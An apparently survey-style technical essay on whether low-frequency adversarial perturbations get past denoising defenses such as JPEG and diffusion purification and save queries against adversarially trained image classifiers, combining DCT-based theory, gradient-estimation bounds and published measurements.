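# Low-frequency attacks against adversarially trained and denoising defenses

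## Image frequencies, attacks and defenses: what the comparison involves

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets the label wrong, and the alteration is called a perturbation. A low-frequency perturbation contains only smooth, broad patches that grow a little lighter or darker across the image, with no speckle from one pixel to the next.

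The comparison involves two separate questions. The first is whether low-frequency perturbations get past defenses that clean the input before classifying it. The second is whether they still reduce the number of queries (calls to the model) an attacker needs when the model has been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images.

A low-frequency attack could get past every denoising filter and save no queries against an adversarially trained model, or the reverse. Whether a perturbation gets past a filter depends on what the filter removes. If the filter strips out fine detail and leaves broad patterns alone, a perturbation made of broad patterns will survive, however many queries it took to find. Query savings are measured by comparing two attacks on the same model, and an adversarially trained classifier may have no filter to get past. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019)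 found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adversarial training already pushes perturbations toward low frequencies, so it isn't obvious that an attacker gains anything by restricting the search to low frequencies.

### Perturbations and their budgets

Write $h$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. An untargeted attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ with $h(x+\delta) \neq y$. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-10, whose 32-pixel images fall into ten. Either kind is trivial if the attacker may repaint the whole picture, so researchers impose a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, write the attacker's problem as

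$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(h(x+\delta), y),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right answer. With $p = \infty$ the budget caps the change to any single pixel value. With $p = 2$ it caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

The 2017 NeurIPS contest, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), capped the change to each pixel at 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, instead counted their main untargeted attack as successful once the mean squared error fell below 0.001, which limits the perturbation of a 224-pixel color image to a Euclidean length of 12.27. A perturbation can meet either limit and break the other. Moving every value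 by the full 16/255 would give a length of 24.3, about twice Guo and colleagues' limit, while changing a handful of pixels drastically could satisfy the Euclidean limit and break the per-pixel one.

Perturbations with equal budgets also aren't always equally visible. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, observed that at 16/255 people can see low-frequency perturbations but not unrestricted ones. Maiya and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations imperceptible at 4/255 on ImageNet. So when a low-frequency attack outperforms an unrestricted one at the same $\epsilon$, it may also make a change that a person would notice.

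### What the attacker can use

A white-box attack uses the gradients of the model it attacks, which show how the loss responds to each pixel. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step: $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, projects the perturbation back within the budget $\epsilon$.

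Sharma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack for attackers with less access. In a grey-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a classifier alone, then tries it on the same classifier with a defense placed in front. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on a different one.

A query attack uses only the model's outputs, without access to its gradients. Guo and colleagues adapted two such attacks, one that uses only the top label and one that uses scores. The first, the boundary attack, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves toward the original in random steps, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. The second, the natural evolution strategies (NES) attack, estimates a gradient from the losses at random points nearby. Both sample randomly in a space with as many dimensions as the image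 has pixel values. Guo and colleagues estimate that this usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 queries on ImageNet, whereas a white-box attack may need as few as ten gradients. Sampling from a smaller space can reduce the number of queries, and in their experiments on an undefended model it did so two- to fourfold.

(The literature uses "black-box" for both transfer attacks and query attacks. Sharma and colleagues mean the former, Guo and colleagues mostly the latter, and a result about one tells a reader little about the other.)

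The designer of an adaptive attack knows about the defense and optimizes through it. A grey-box attack isn't adaptive, because it computes the perturbation without using the defense. Its success is evidence against the defense, but a better-informed attacker may still succeed where it fails.

### Splitting a perturbation into frequencies

Frequency here means how fast brightness varies across the image. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) separates slow from fast by rewriting $N$ numbers as a weighted sum of $N$ cosine patterns. For a row of pixel values $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the weight on pattern $k$ is

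$$g[k] = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N},$$

with $\lambda_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$ and $\lambda_k = \sqrt{2/N}$ otherwise.

If an attacker brightens a row of four pixels by 3, 1, 3 and 1 units, the discrete cosine transform of those changes has coefficients 4, 0.77, 0 and 1.85. The 4 represents the overall brightening, the 0.77 a gentle slope from left to right, and the 1.85 the fast zigzag. Setting the last two coefficients to zero and transforming back gives changes of 2.5, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.5, which keep the brightening and the slope but not the zigzag.

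For an image, the discrete cosine transform (DCT) runs along both the rows and columns of each color channel. It produces a square grid of coefficients for each channel, with the lowest frequencies in the top-left corner. The inverse transform recovers the image exactly. The DCT also preserves Euclidean length, so an $\ell_2$ budget is the same for pixels and coefficients.

Restricting an attack then takes three steps: transform the perturbation, keep only the lowest $n \times n$ coefficients, transform back. Sharma and colleagues write this as

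$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta) = \mathrm{IDCT}(\mathrm{Mask}(\mathrm{DCT}(\delta)))$$

and put the mask inside the loss, so that the attack optimizes only the frequencies that will survive. They also built control masks that keep equally many coefficients from the high end, from the middle, or at random. Without those controls, nobody could tell whether a low-frequency attack does well because its frequencies are low or simply because it has fewer numbers to search over.

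The share of coefficients kept falls with the square of $n$, so the restriction is more severe than it sounds. Sharma and colleagues worked with 299-pixel images, and their standard mask keeps 128 of the 299 rows and columns, which is 43% of each side but only $128^2/299^2 \approx 18.3\%$ of the coefficients. Guo and colleagues kept a much smaller share. A 224-pixel color image has $3 \times 224 \times 224 = 150{,}528$ dimensions, and keeping one eighth of each side leaves $3 \times 28 \times 28 = 2{,}352$, or one in 64. "Low frequency" thus refers to quite different subspaces in different papers. Maiya and colleagues use the term for roughly the lower half of a 64-band spectrum.

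Under a per-pixel budget, most gradient attacks take the sign of the gradient, which turns smooth slopes into sharp steps. In the four-pixel example, the pure slope pattern (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65) becomes (1, 1, −1, −1), and the zigzag accounts for about 15% of the new row's squared length. Maiya and colleagues point out that their $\ell_\infty$ perturbations extend outside the chosen band for this reason, while their $\ell_2$ perturbations do not.

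### Two families of defense

Denoising defenses clean the input and leave the classifier unchanged. The oldest one discussed here, JPEG compression, applies the DCT to small square blocks and rounds the coefficients, most coarsely at high frequencies. Among the top four entries in the 2017 contest, one used median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. Another used the trained denoiser of *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), a network whose training loss compares the classifier's outputs on the clean and denoised images. The other two relied on random resizing and padding, and on geometric changes such as shears and rotations. These transformations don't target any particular frequency band.

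Diffusion purification is the modern member of the family. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start by mixing the attacked image $x_a$ with Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,z,$$

where $\alpha$ shrinks from 1 toward 0 as the diffusion time $t^*$ grows. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into plausible images step by step, then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Everything hangs on $t^*$. As *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) puts the trade-off, too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much erases what the picture shows. An adaptive attack on such a system has to carry gradients back through the whole denoising process. Done naively, this takes memory in proportion to the number of steps, and Nie and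 colleagues got around it by solving a second equation for the gradient.

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is an attack within the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, and the outer minimization is ordinary training of the weights $\theta$ on the attacked images. How well this works depends on how well the training attack solves the inner maximization.

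*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) brought adversarial training to ImageNet using one-step attacks, which take little compute. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) then showed that a model can minimize the training loss by distorting its loss surface near each image, so that one-step attacks move in the wrong direction. One such network misclassified 26.6% of images under a one-step attack, and 64.8% when the attack took a small random step first. The paper's remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training perturbations from other, fixed models, whose gradients the network being trained cannot affect. This helped considerably against transfer attacks but did not make models robust to white-box attacks with several steps.

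Mądry and colleagues introduced multi-step adversarial training, which runs PGD against the current model throughout training. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried.

The adversarially trained ImageNet model in Sharma and colleagues' experiments is Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble model. If it is vulnerable to low-frequency attacks, the cause could be the weak attacks used in its training, and a model trained on multi-step attacks may not share the vulnerability. The top four contest entries all put a preprocessor in front of classifiers that included this same model, so a result against any of them reflects both adversarial training and preprocessing. Only a comparison with and without the preprocessor can separate the two effects.

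### The assumption behind filtering

The debate started from the belief that adversarial noise is high-frequency. Maiya and colleagues trace this belief to a loose inference that because people can't see the perturbations, they must consist of fine detail. The belief also had some basis in evidence. Guo and colleagues note that attacks that search the full space tend to return small changes scattered over individual pixels. If all attacks looked like that, filtering could remove the noise with little loss of recognizable content, since natural images carry most of that content in the low frequencies. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) proposed JPEG as a defense for this reason in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, and *Guessing Smart* (2018) describes the 2017 winners as defenses "designed to filter high-frequency noise".

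Early tests of JPEG compression as a defense were encouraging, but only for small perturbations. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked an ImageNet classifier with one-step perturbations of 1/255. The attack lowered the average probability of the originally predicted label from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and JPEG compression raised it back to just over 0.4. Compression barely helped against perturbations of 5/255 and 10/255.

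Attackers don't have to use the high-frequency perturbations that attack algorithms tend to produce. Yin and colleagues argue that the statistics of adversarial perturbations depend on how the adversary constructs them, so an attacker who deliberately searches the low frequencies should find errors there. RBC Borealis, in its account of Sharma and colleagues' work, draws the same inference about defenses designed against high-frequency noise. JPEG is poorly suited to stopping such an attacker. It works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the slowest pattern it can distinguish from a flat block goes through half a wave in 8 pixels. Every pattern in Guo and colleagues' one-eighth subspace varies more slowly than that. Diffusion purification rests on a related premise. Nie and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as "small local structures" that added noise will wash out, but a broad low-frequency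 tint isn't local, though it may be small.

Some recent work still makes this assumption. *FeatureLens* (2025), a detector of adversarial images, uses amplified high frequencies as one of its cues, and *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) places the energy of perturbations in the middle and high bands. Other recent findings fit the assumption poorly. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that attacks work through the middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, but through the low and middle ones in transformers, the newer architecture. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran PGD at 8/255 on vision-language models, which take both images and text, and found it highly effective whether it was confined to low frequencies, confined to high ones, or unrestricted. *Frame the adversary* (2026) reports that attacks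 confined to structured transform domains can be highly effective even against adversarially trained models, but this finding doesn't establish how many queries they need.

### Measures of success

Attack success rate is the share of images on which the attack achieves its goal. Das and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which is sensible because the model gets the others wrong anyway. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. If a model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 40% of those, its robust accuracy is 54%. Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack or set of attacks, and a high average can hide poor results against some of them. Tramèr and colleagues report that the winning 2017 defense scored 95.3% overall but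 as little as 11.8% against some entries.

Query attacks need a third measure because most of them succeed if given enough queries. This is usually the median number of queries needed to reach a fixed perturbation budget, and the query advantage is the unrestricted attack's median divided by the low-frequency attack's. Medians that leave out failures, as Guo and colleagues' do, can mislead. Suppose attack A fools a model on five easy images out of ten, with 1,000 queries each, and fails on the rest. Attack B needs the same 1,000 queries on each easy image and 9,000 on each of the five hard ones. A's median is 1,000 and B's is 5,000, so A appears to need a fifth as many queries, although B does at least as well on every image. A query advantage can therefore be interpreted only alongside both attacks' success rates and the cap on queries.

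## What theory predicts for each kind of defense

A classifier's loss is roughly linear near any image, so a small perturbation $\delta$ raises it by about $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the loss gradient at that image. This approximation is crude, but it's enough to work out what an attacker gains or loses by keeping only the low frequencies of $\delta$.

Suppose the gradient $g$ has length 1 and so does every perturbation $\delta$, as under a Euclidean budget. The attacker's best choice is then $\delta = g$, which gains 1. Let $\rho$ be the share of the gradient's energy (its squared length) that lies in a low-frequency subspace. The best perturbation in that subspace is the low-frequency part of $g$, rescaled to length 1, and it gains $\sqrt{\rho}$. Since $\rho$ is at most 1, the restriction never helps a white-box attacker who faces no filter. Matching the unrestricted gain takes a perturbation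 $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ times as long, which has $1/\rho$ times the mean squared error.

Guo and colleagues measured this effect with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a white-box method that searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. When restricted to 1/64 of the dimensions, the attack still fooled an undefended ImageNet model on every image, but with about 2.5 times the mean squared error of the unrestricted attack. In an exactly linear model, that would put $\rho$ near 0.4. The other values of $\rho$ below and the filter strengths are illustrative unless a source is named.

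### Filtering

With a linear filter $H$ in front of the classifier, the gain from a perturbation $\delta$ is $g^\top H\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient. For example, the filter might pass low frequencies unchanged and multiply high ones by 0.1, with the gradient's energy split equally between the two.

A grey-box attacker who ignores the filter still uses $\delta = g$. The gain falls from 1 to $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$, because half the perturbation's energy is in frequencies that the filter mostly removes. The low-frequency attack gains $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, with or without the filter. An attacker who knows the filter would choose $\delta$ proportional to $H^\top g$ and gain $\sqrt{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.711$. The low-frequency attack does almost as well without knowing the filter, because it correctly assumes that the defense removes mostly high frequencies.

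The result depends on how strongly the filter cuts high frequencies. If a share $s$ of the gradient's energy is low-frequency and the filter multiplies high frequencies by $h$, the low-frequency attack beats the unrestricted grey-box attack when

$$h < \frac{\sqrt{s}}{1+\sqrt{s}}.$$

For $s = 0.5$ the threshold is 0.41, so the unrestricted attack would still do better against a mild filter that passes half of the high-frequency amplitude. With $h = 0.1$, the low-frequency attack does better once $s$ exceeds about 1.2%. That advantage may not matter much, because at $s = 1.2\%$ both attacks gain only about 0.11 and the filter is effective against both.

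Real denoising defenses aren't fixed linear filters. JPEG rounds coefficients, so it can erase a small low-frequency perturbation and let a larger one through. Diffusion purification adds noise at every frequency, and how much of the perturbation survives at each frequency depends on its size relative to the noise there. The calculation also assumes that the classifier's gradient is the same at the filtered image as at the original.

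### Estimating a gradient from queries

A query attacker has to estimate $g$. If the model returns scores, the attacker can add a short probe in a random direction $u$ and measure the change in loss, which reveals $g^\top u$. In *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) prove that the best estimate from such probes is the projection of $g$ onto the span of the probed directions. They judge an estimate by the squared cosine of its angle to $g$, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a perpendicular one.

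Take $q$ random probes at right angles to each other in a space of $d$ dimensions. On average each captures $1/d$ of the gradient's energy, so the expected squared cosine is $q/d$. If the probes come from a low-frequency subspace of $k$ dimensions instead, they share out only the energy $\rho$ that lies there, but they share it among $k$ directions:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \frac{q}{d}\ \text{(unrestricted)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \rho\,\frac{q}{k}\ \text{(low-frequency, } q \le k\text{)}.$$

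The unrestricted attack therefore needs $\rho\, d/k$ times as many probes as the low-frequency attack to get an equally good estimate. This ratio is the predicted query advantage. It equals 1 when $\rho = k/d$, the average share of the energy in a randomly chosen $k$-dimensional subspace, so low frequencies help only if they hold a larger share than that.

The table shows this for a $224 \times 224$ color image, with $d = 150{,}528$ and $k = 2{,}352$, so $k/d = 1/64$. It also shows how much the same restriction hinders a white-box attacker.

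| Energy share $\rho$ | White-box: length needed, relative to unrestricted | Probes for a squared cosine of 0.01, unrestricted | Same, low-frequency | Query advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 8 | 1,505 | 1,505 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1,505 | 94 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 1,505 | 31 | 48 |

The restricted estimate stops improving at $q = k$ probes, when the attacker knows the whole low-frequency part of the gradient and the squared cosine equals $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.25$, an unrestricted attacker would need 37,632 probes to match this accuracy for a single gradient. Practical attacks use far fewer probes per estimate, so the limit rarely matters for one step.

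Many attacks draw their probes independently, without making them perpendicular. A theorem in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) covers this case for any distribution of unit-length probes. Substituting uniform sampling from the subspace into its formula gives $\rho\,q/(q+k-1)$ in place of $\rho\,q/k$. With 100 probes and $\rho = 0.25$, the estimate improves by a factor of about 15 instead of 16, so independence reduces the improvement only slightly while $q$ is far below $k$.

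For smooth convex losses, a 2021 analysis by Cheng and colleagues showed that the number of steps that guarantees a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the expected squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients. But classifier losses aren't convex, and the analysis leaves that case open, so a better gradient estimate may not reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Cheng and colleagues also noted that an attack restricted to a subspace may never reach the overall optimum, however many queries it makes.

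### The effect of adversarial training

The shift toward low frequencies that Yin and colleagues found in adversarially trained models makes the restriction redundant for a white-box attack. At $\rho = 0.75$, the gradient already points mostly into the subspace, and discarding the rest reduces the gain by 13%.

The reasoning fails for a query attack because the attacker starts from random probes, not from the gradient. The unrestricted estimate has an expected squared cosine of $q/d$, which doesn't depend on $\rho$, so a smoother gradient doesn't make random probes in the full space any more likely to line up with it. An estimate with a squared cosine of 0.01 has 99% of its energy at right angles to the gradient, scattered over all frequencies. The restricted attack does benefit from a smoother gradient, and if training raises $\rho$ from 0.25 to 0.75, its predicted query advantage rises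 from 16-fold to 48-fold.

The theory predicts that if a defense shifts the model's gradient spectrum toward low frequencies, restricting the attack to those frequencies helps a query attacker more but still doesn't help a white-box attacker. This prediction concerns the ratio of queries needed with and without the restriction, so both kinds of query attack may well need many more queries against an adversarially trained model than against an undefended one. The prediction also depends on how far the spectrum shifts, which has to be measured.

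A filter has a similar effect. An attacker who queries a filtered classifier estimates $H^\top g$, and in the example above 99% of that vector's energy is low-frequency, compared with 50% for $g$. If the low frequencies are the lowest 1/64 of the coefficients, the predicted advantage rises from 32-fold to 63-fold. By this argument, a defense that removes high frequencies makes low-frequency query attacks relatively more efficient, even without any retraining of the classifier.

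### What published theorems prove

The best-developed analyses concern attackers who see only the top label. *BlackboxBench* (2023) traces a line of such attacks from HopSkipJumpAttack to three successors, QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA. HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the gradient at the decision boundary from random probes in the full input space, while its successors draw their probes from smaller spaces. At the boundary, each probe reveals only whether the label flips, which gives the sign of $g^\top u$ but not its size.

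For perpendicular probes, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, prove that the expected cosine is at most

$$c_k\,\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{q/k},$$

and that it approaches this limit as the probes get shorter. (Their own $\rho$ is a ratio of lengths, the square root of the energy share used here.) The constant $c_k$ lies between $2/\pi$ and 1 and is close to 0.8 in high dimensions, so seeing only labels costs roughly a third of the squared cosine. Because the constant is nearly the same for the subspace and the full space, it drops out of the comparison, and the query advantage is again $\rho\, d/k$.

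Li and colleagues give an example in which the subspace has one sixteenth of the dimensions and contains a quarter of the gradient's energy, which implies a fourfold advantage. (They give the cosine as about 0.06 for 100 probes, but their own upper limit is about 0.05, and the formula gives 0.04.) Their experiments used a subspace of this size on an undefended ImageNet classifier. The low-frequency attack got the mean squared error below 0.001 on 42% of image pairs after 5,000 queries and on 76% after 10,000. HopSkipJumpAttack reached 50% after 10,000 queries and 84% after 20,000. It therefore needed a little under twice as many queries for the same success rate, which is about half the advantage the formula suggests.

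*Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces NonLinear-BA, which replaces the fixed subspace with a trained generative network that turns a few random numbers into a probe. Its main theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the expected cosine for both linear and nonlinear maps. When the directions are perpendicular unit vectors and the model is locally linear, the two bounds are equal and match the QEBA result. The paper also proves that, for a curved model and any given linear map, some nonlinear map has a higher guaranteed cosine. The proof constructs that nonlinear map from the model itself, which a query attacker doesn't have, and finding one efficiently remains an open problem.

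In *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) examine how large the subspace should be. They prove that no estimate inside a subspace can have a cosine above $\sqrt{\rho}$, and they bound the cosine with high probability as well as on average. A smaller subspace takes fewer queries to sample but retains less of the gradient, so they conclude that an optimal size exists. Their attack, PSBA, finds it by enlarging the subspace until, on ten validation images, the distance left after 1,000 queries stops shrinking. The best size was 28 by 28 on all four of their datasets, but 56 by 56 for a commercial face-recognition service.

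The linear model alone predicts a smaller optimum. If the gradient's energy falls steadily with frequency, $\rho/k$ is highest for the smallest subspaces, and an attacker with 100 probes per estimate should search only about 100 dimensions. But the finished perturbation also has to fit in the subspace, so a ceiling that hardly matters for a single gradient estimate can decide whether the whole attack succeeds. When Guo and colleagues restricted their white-box attack to 588 dimensions, success fell to 95.5%, and at 147 dimensions it fell to 56%.

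All these theorems take $\rho$ as given. They prove that an attack needs fewer queries when it searches a subspace that holds much of the gradient, but they can't prove that low frequencies form such a subspace for any real classifier. Attack designers still rely on that premise. For example, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, draw their probes from low DCT frequencies on the grounds that these contain the gradient information.

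Lower bounds on queries don't rule out the savings. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) argue that an attacker needs on the order of $d$ queries against quadratic neural networks on a synthetic task, even with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the task. The data lie on concentric spheres, which look the same from every direction, so no subspace is better to search than any other. Photographs don't have that symmetry. The bound also counts the queries needed to attack the whole data distribution, not one image.

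### Where the linear model breaks down

For Guo and colleagues' figures, a $\rho$ of 0.4 in one sixty-fourth of the dimensions, the formula predicts a 26-fold query advantage, but their query attacks on undefended models reduced the number of queries by a factor of only two to four. The comparison is loose because their boundary attack chose its subspace separately for each image and doesn't estimate gradients. Even so, it would be unwise to trust the formula for more than the direction of an effect.

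The approximation is even less reliable for adversarially trained models, because fooling them takes larger perturbations, over which the gradient and therefore $\rho$ can change. A fixed perturbation budget also limits the low-frequency attack, however many queries it makes. At $\rho = 0.75$, a low-frequency perturbation must be 15% longer than an unrestricted one, so the attack fails on an image for which the unrestricted attack needs 90% of the budget. At $\rho = 0.25$, it can succeed only on images for which the unrestricted attack needs half the budget or less.

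Restricting an attack to low frequencies gives a smaller query advantage on small images. A CIFAR-10 image has $3 \times 32 \times 32 = 3{,}072$ dimensions, so an unrestricted attacker reaches a squared cosine of 0.01 with 31 probes, compared with 1,505 for a 224-pixel image. If an attack needs the same 28 by 28 patterns that worked best for Zhang and colleagues, $d/k$ is only 1.3, and the query advantage can't exceed that factor. Their CIFAR-10 and MNIST results don't contradict this, because they enlarged those images to 224 pixels before attacking. MNIST digits are originally 28 pixels wide, so the "optimal" subspace has the dimensions of the original image, and much of the query advantage may come from undoing the enlargement.

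Curvature matters because a label-only probe has a finite length and can point the wrong way if the boundary's bend over that length outweighs the slope along the probe. Suppose this happens whenever the probe's cosine with the gradient is below 0.01. A random probe in 150,528 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.0026, so most of its labels are unreliable. In the 2,352-dimensional subspace, the typical cosine is 0.010 for $\rho = 0.25$ and 0.018 for $\rho = 0.75$. Under the general bound of Li and colleagues (2021), the subspace estimate then keeps at least 25% or 71% of its ideal cosine, respectively, while the bound for the full space is negative and so guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, so they don't show that an unrestricted attack would fail, but they do suggest that curvature needn't favor it.

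Rounding pushes attackers toward longer probes, for which the curvature of the decision boundary causes more error in the gradient estimate. QEBA's default probe changes each pixel value by at most 1/150,528 of the brightness range on average, but an 8-bit image can't represent changes smaller than 1/255. For attacks on online services, Li and colleagues (2020) compute the estimate from the perturbation that remains after rounding. This keeps the estimate consistent with the image the model received, but the rounding errors spread over all frequencies, so the probes are no longer purely low-frequency. A defense that quantizes its input creates the same difficulty for every query attacker, including one who can send unrounded images.

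## Measurements of which frequencies classifiers react to

Whether adversarial training makes low-frequency query attacks relatively more efficient depends on $\rho$, the share of the loss gradient's energy in the low-frequency subspace. Researchers have measured frequency sensitivity by adding random noise at chosen frequencies and counting the errors, by computing the spectrum of the gradient, and by attacking the model with perturbations confined to a frequency band. These measurements can change in different directions after adversarial training, so they are not interchangeable measures of sensitivity to low frequencies.

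The linear model shows why. Let $g_B$ be the part of the gradient $g$ that lies in a band $B$ of $k_B$ dimensions, and suppose the model makes an error once the loss has risen by $m$. The measurements then correspond to

$$\underbrace{v\,\frac{\|g_B\|}{\sqrt{k_B}}}_{\text{typical change under noise of length } v} \qquad \underbrace{\rho_B=\frac{\|g_B\|^2}{\|g\|^2}}_{\text{share of the spectrum}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{m}{\|g_B\|}}_{\text{shortest attack in the band}}$$

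Suppose a standard model's gradient has energy 1 in the low frequencies and 3 in the high ones, so the low-frequency share is $\rho = 0.25$. Adversarial training cuts these energies to 0.3 and 0.1 and leaves $m$ unchanged. The share rises to $\rho = 0.75$, but the shortest successful attack also becomes 1.8 times as long in the low frequencies and 5.5 times as long in the high ones. A researcher who attacks each band will report that training improved robustness in both, while one who plots the normalized spectrum will report a shift to low frequencies. Both would be right, and much of the published disagreement is of this kind. The predicted query advantage depends only on $\rho$.

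### Errors under random noise

Yin and colleagues introduced the Fourier heat map, which shows a model's error rate for one wave pattern at a time. For each frequency $(i,j)$ they build a pattern $U_{i,j}$ of length 1 that contains only that wave, and add it to a test image $X$:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $v$ sets the length of the perturbation and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. They treat each color channel independently, measure the error rate over many images, and color the cell $(i,j)$ accordingly. The slowest waves sit at the center of the map.

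Their CIFAR-10 maps use $v = 4$ and 1,000 test images. The standard model makes many errors under every wave except those with the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained model is far more robust to high-frequency waves and slightly less robust to the lowest-frequency ones. Training on images with added Gaussian noise has much the same effect.

A second test replaced the single waves with Gaussian noise, filtered to a chosen band and rescaled to length 8. When the band was a square of width 3 around the lowest frequency, the standard model had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained model had a much lower error rate than the standard one.

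This is the strongest evidence that adversarial training makes a model worse at low frequencies, but it covers very little of the spectrum. A square of width 3 contains nine of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients in each channel, which represent the average brightness and waves that complete at most one cycle across the image in each direction. The noise is also large. A length of 8 means a root-mean-square change of at least 36/255 per pixel value, while adversarial training on CIFAR-10 commonly allows 8/255. The noise resembles a change in lighting or weather more than an attack, and the same adversarially trained model's accuracy falls from 90% to 73% on images with artificial fog. These results don't establish that adversarial training makes small, optimized low-frequency perturbations easier to find.

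The ImageNet heat maps in the same paper compare a standard model with one trained with Gaussian noise and one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. Noise training again improves robustness to high-frequency waves but reduces it for low-frequency ones. None of the three models is adversarially trained, so these maps don't test the premise on ImageNet.

### The spectrum of the gradient

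Yin and colleagues made a measurement closer to $\rho$. They ran PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image, subtracted the originals from the successfully attacked images, and averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the differences. The perturbations were spread roughly evenly over all frequencies for the standard model, but lay mostly in the low frequencies for the adversarially trained model, much like the content of natural images.

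An even spectrum is "high-frequency" only compared with photographs, whose energy falls steeply as frequency rises. If the gradient's spectrum is as even as that of the perturbations, each subspace holds a share of the gradient proportional to its dimension, and the query formula predicts no advantage from restricting the search. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training may therefore create a query advantage that doesn't exist against the standard model.

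Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, found the same low-frequency concentration on an adversarially trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network. They then filtered the attacked CIFAR-10 images, keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 frequency coefficients. Removing three quarters of the spectrum raised accuracy under PGD only from 43.1% to 46.1%, so the attack depended little on the frequencies removed. Carlini-Wagner perturbations were much more fragile. Even the mildest filter, which kept 28 by 28 coefficients, raised accuracy from 39.8% to 61.1%, probably because that attack stops just past the decision boundary and almost any change to the image undoes it.

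The first layer of the network changed too. Huang and colleagues (2022) measured the ratio of the size of its average activation to the size of the variation around that average. This ratio rose from 1.0 to 2.0 over standard training and from 1.0 to 6.4 over adversarial training.

All of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10, and Maiya and colleagues argue that the field generalized from an unusual dataset. They used gradients to measure how the model's largest output responds to each frequency of the perturbation during a PGD attack. They averaged the results over each validation set for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the standard model's gradients leaned toward high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them toward low ones. On the other two datasets, the standard model's gradients already lay in the low and middle frequencies.

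They also checked whether something other than the dataset could explain the difference. The pattern was the same with a second architecture, VGG-16, and with Euclidean attacks on the standard models. Shrinking the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images before training didn't make them behave like CIFAR-10, so image size doesn't explain the difference either.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that the notion of a shift from high to low frequencies "is not entirely true". Their own maps, however, show adversarial training concentrating the gradients further on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. They differ from earlier work over where standard models start, and hardly at all over the direction in which training moves them. (The maps can't show how far. Histogram equalization, which the researchers applied to make them readable, preserves the ranking of the frequencies but not the ratios between them.)

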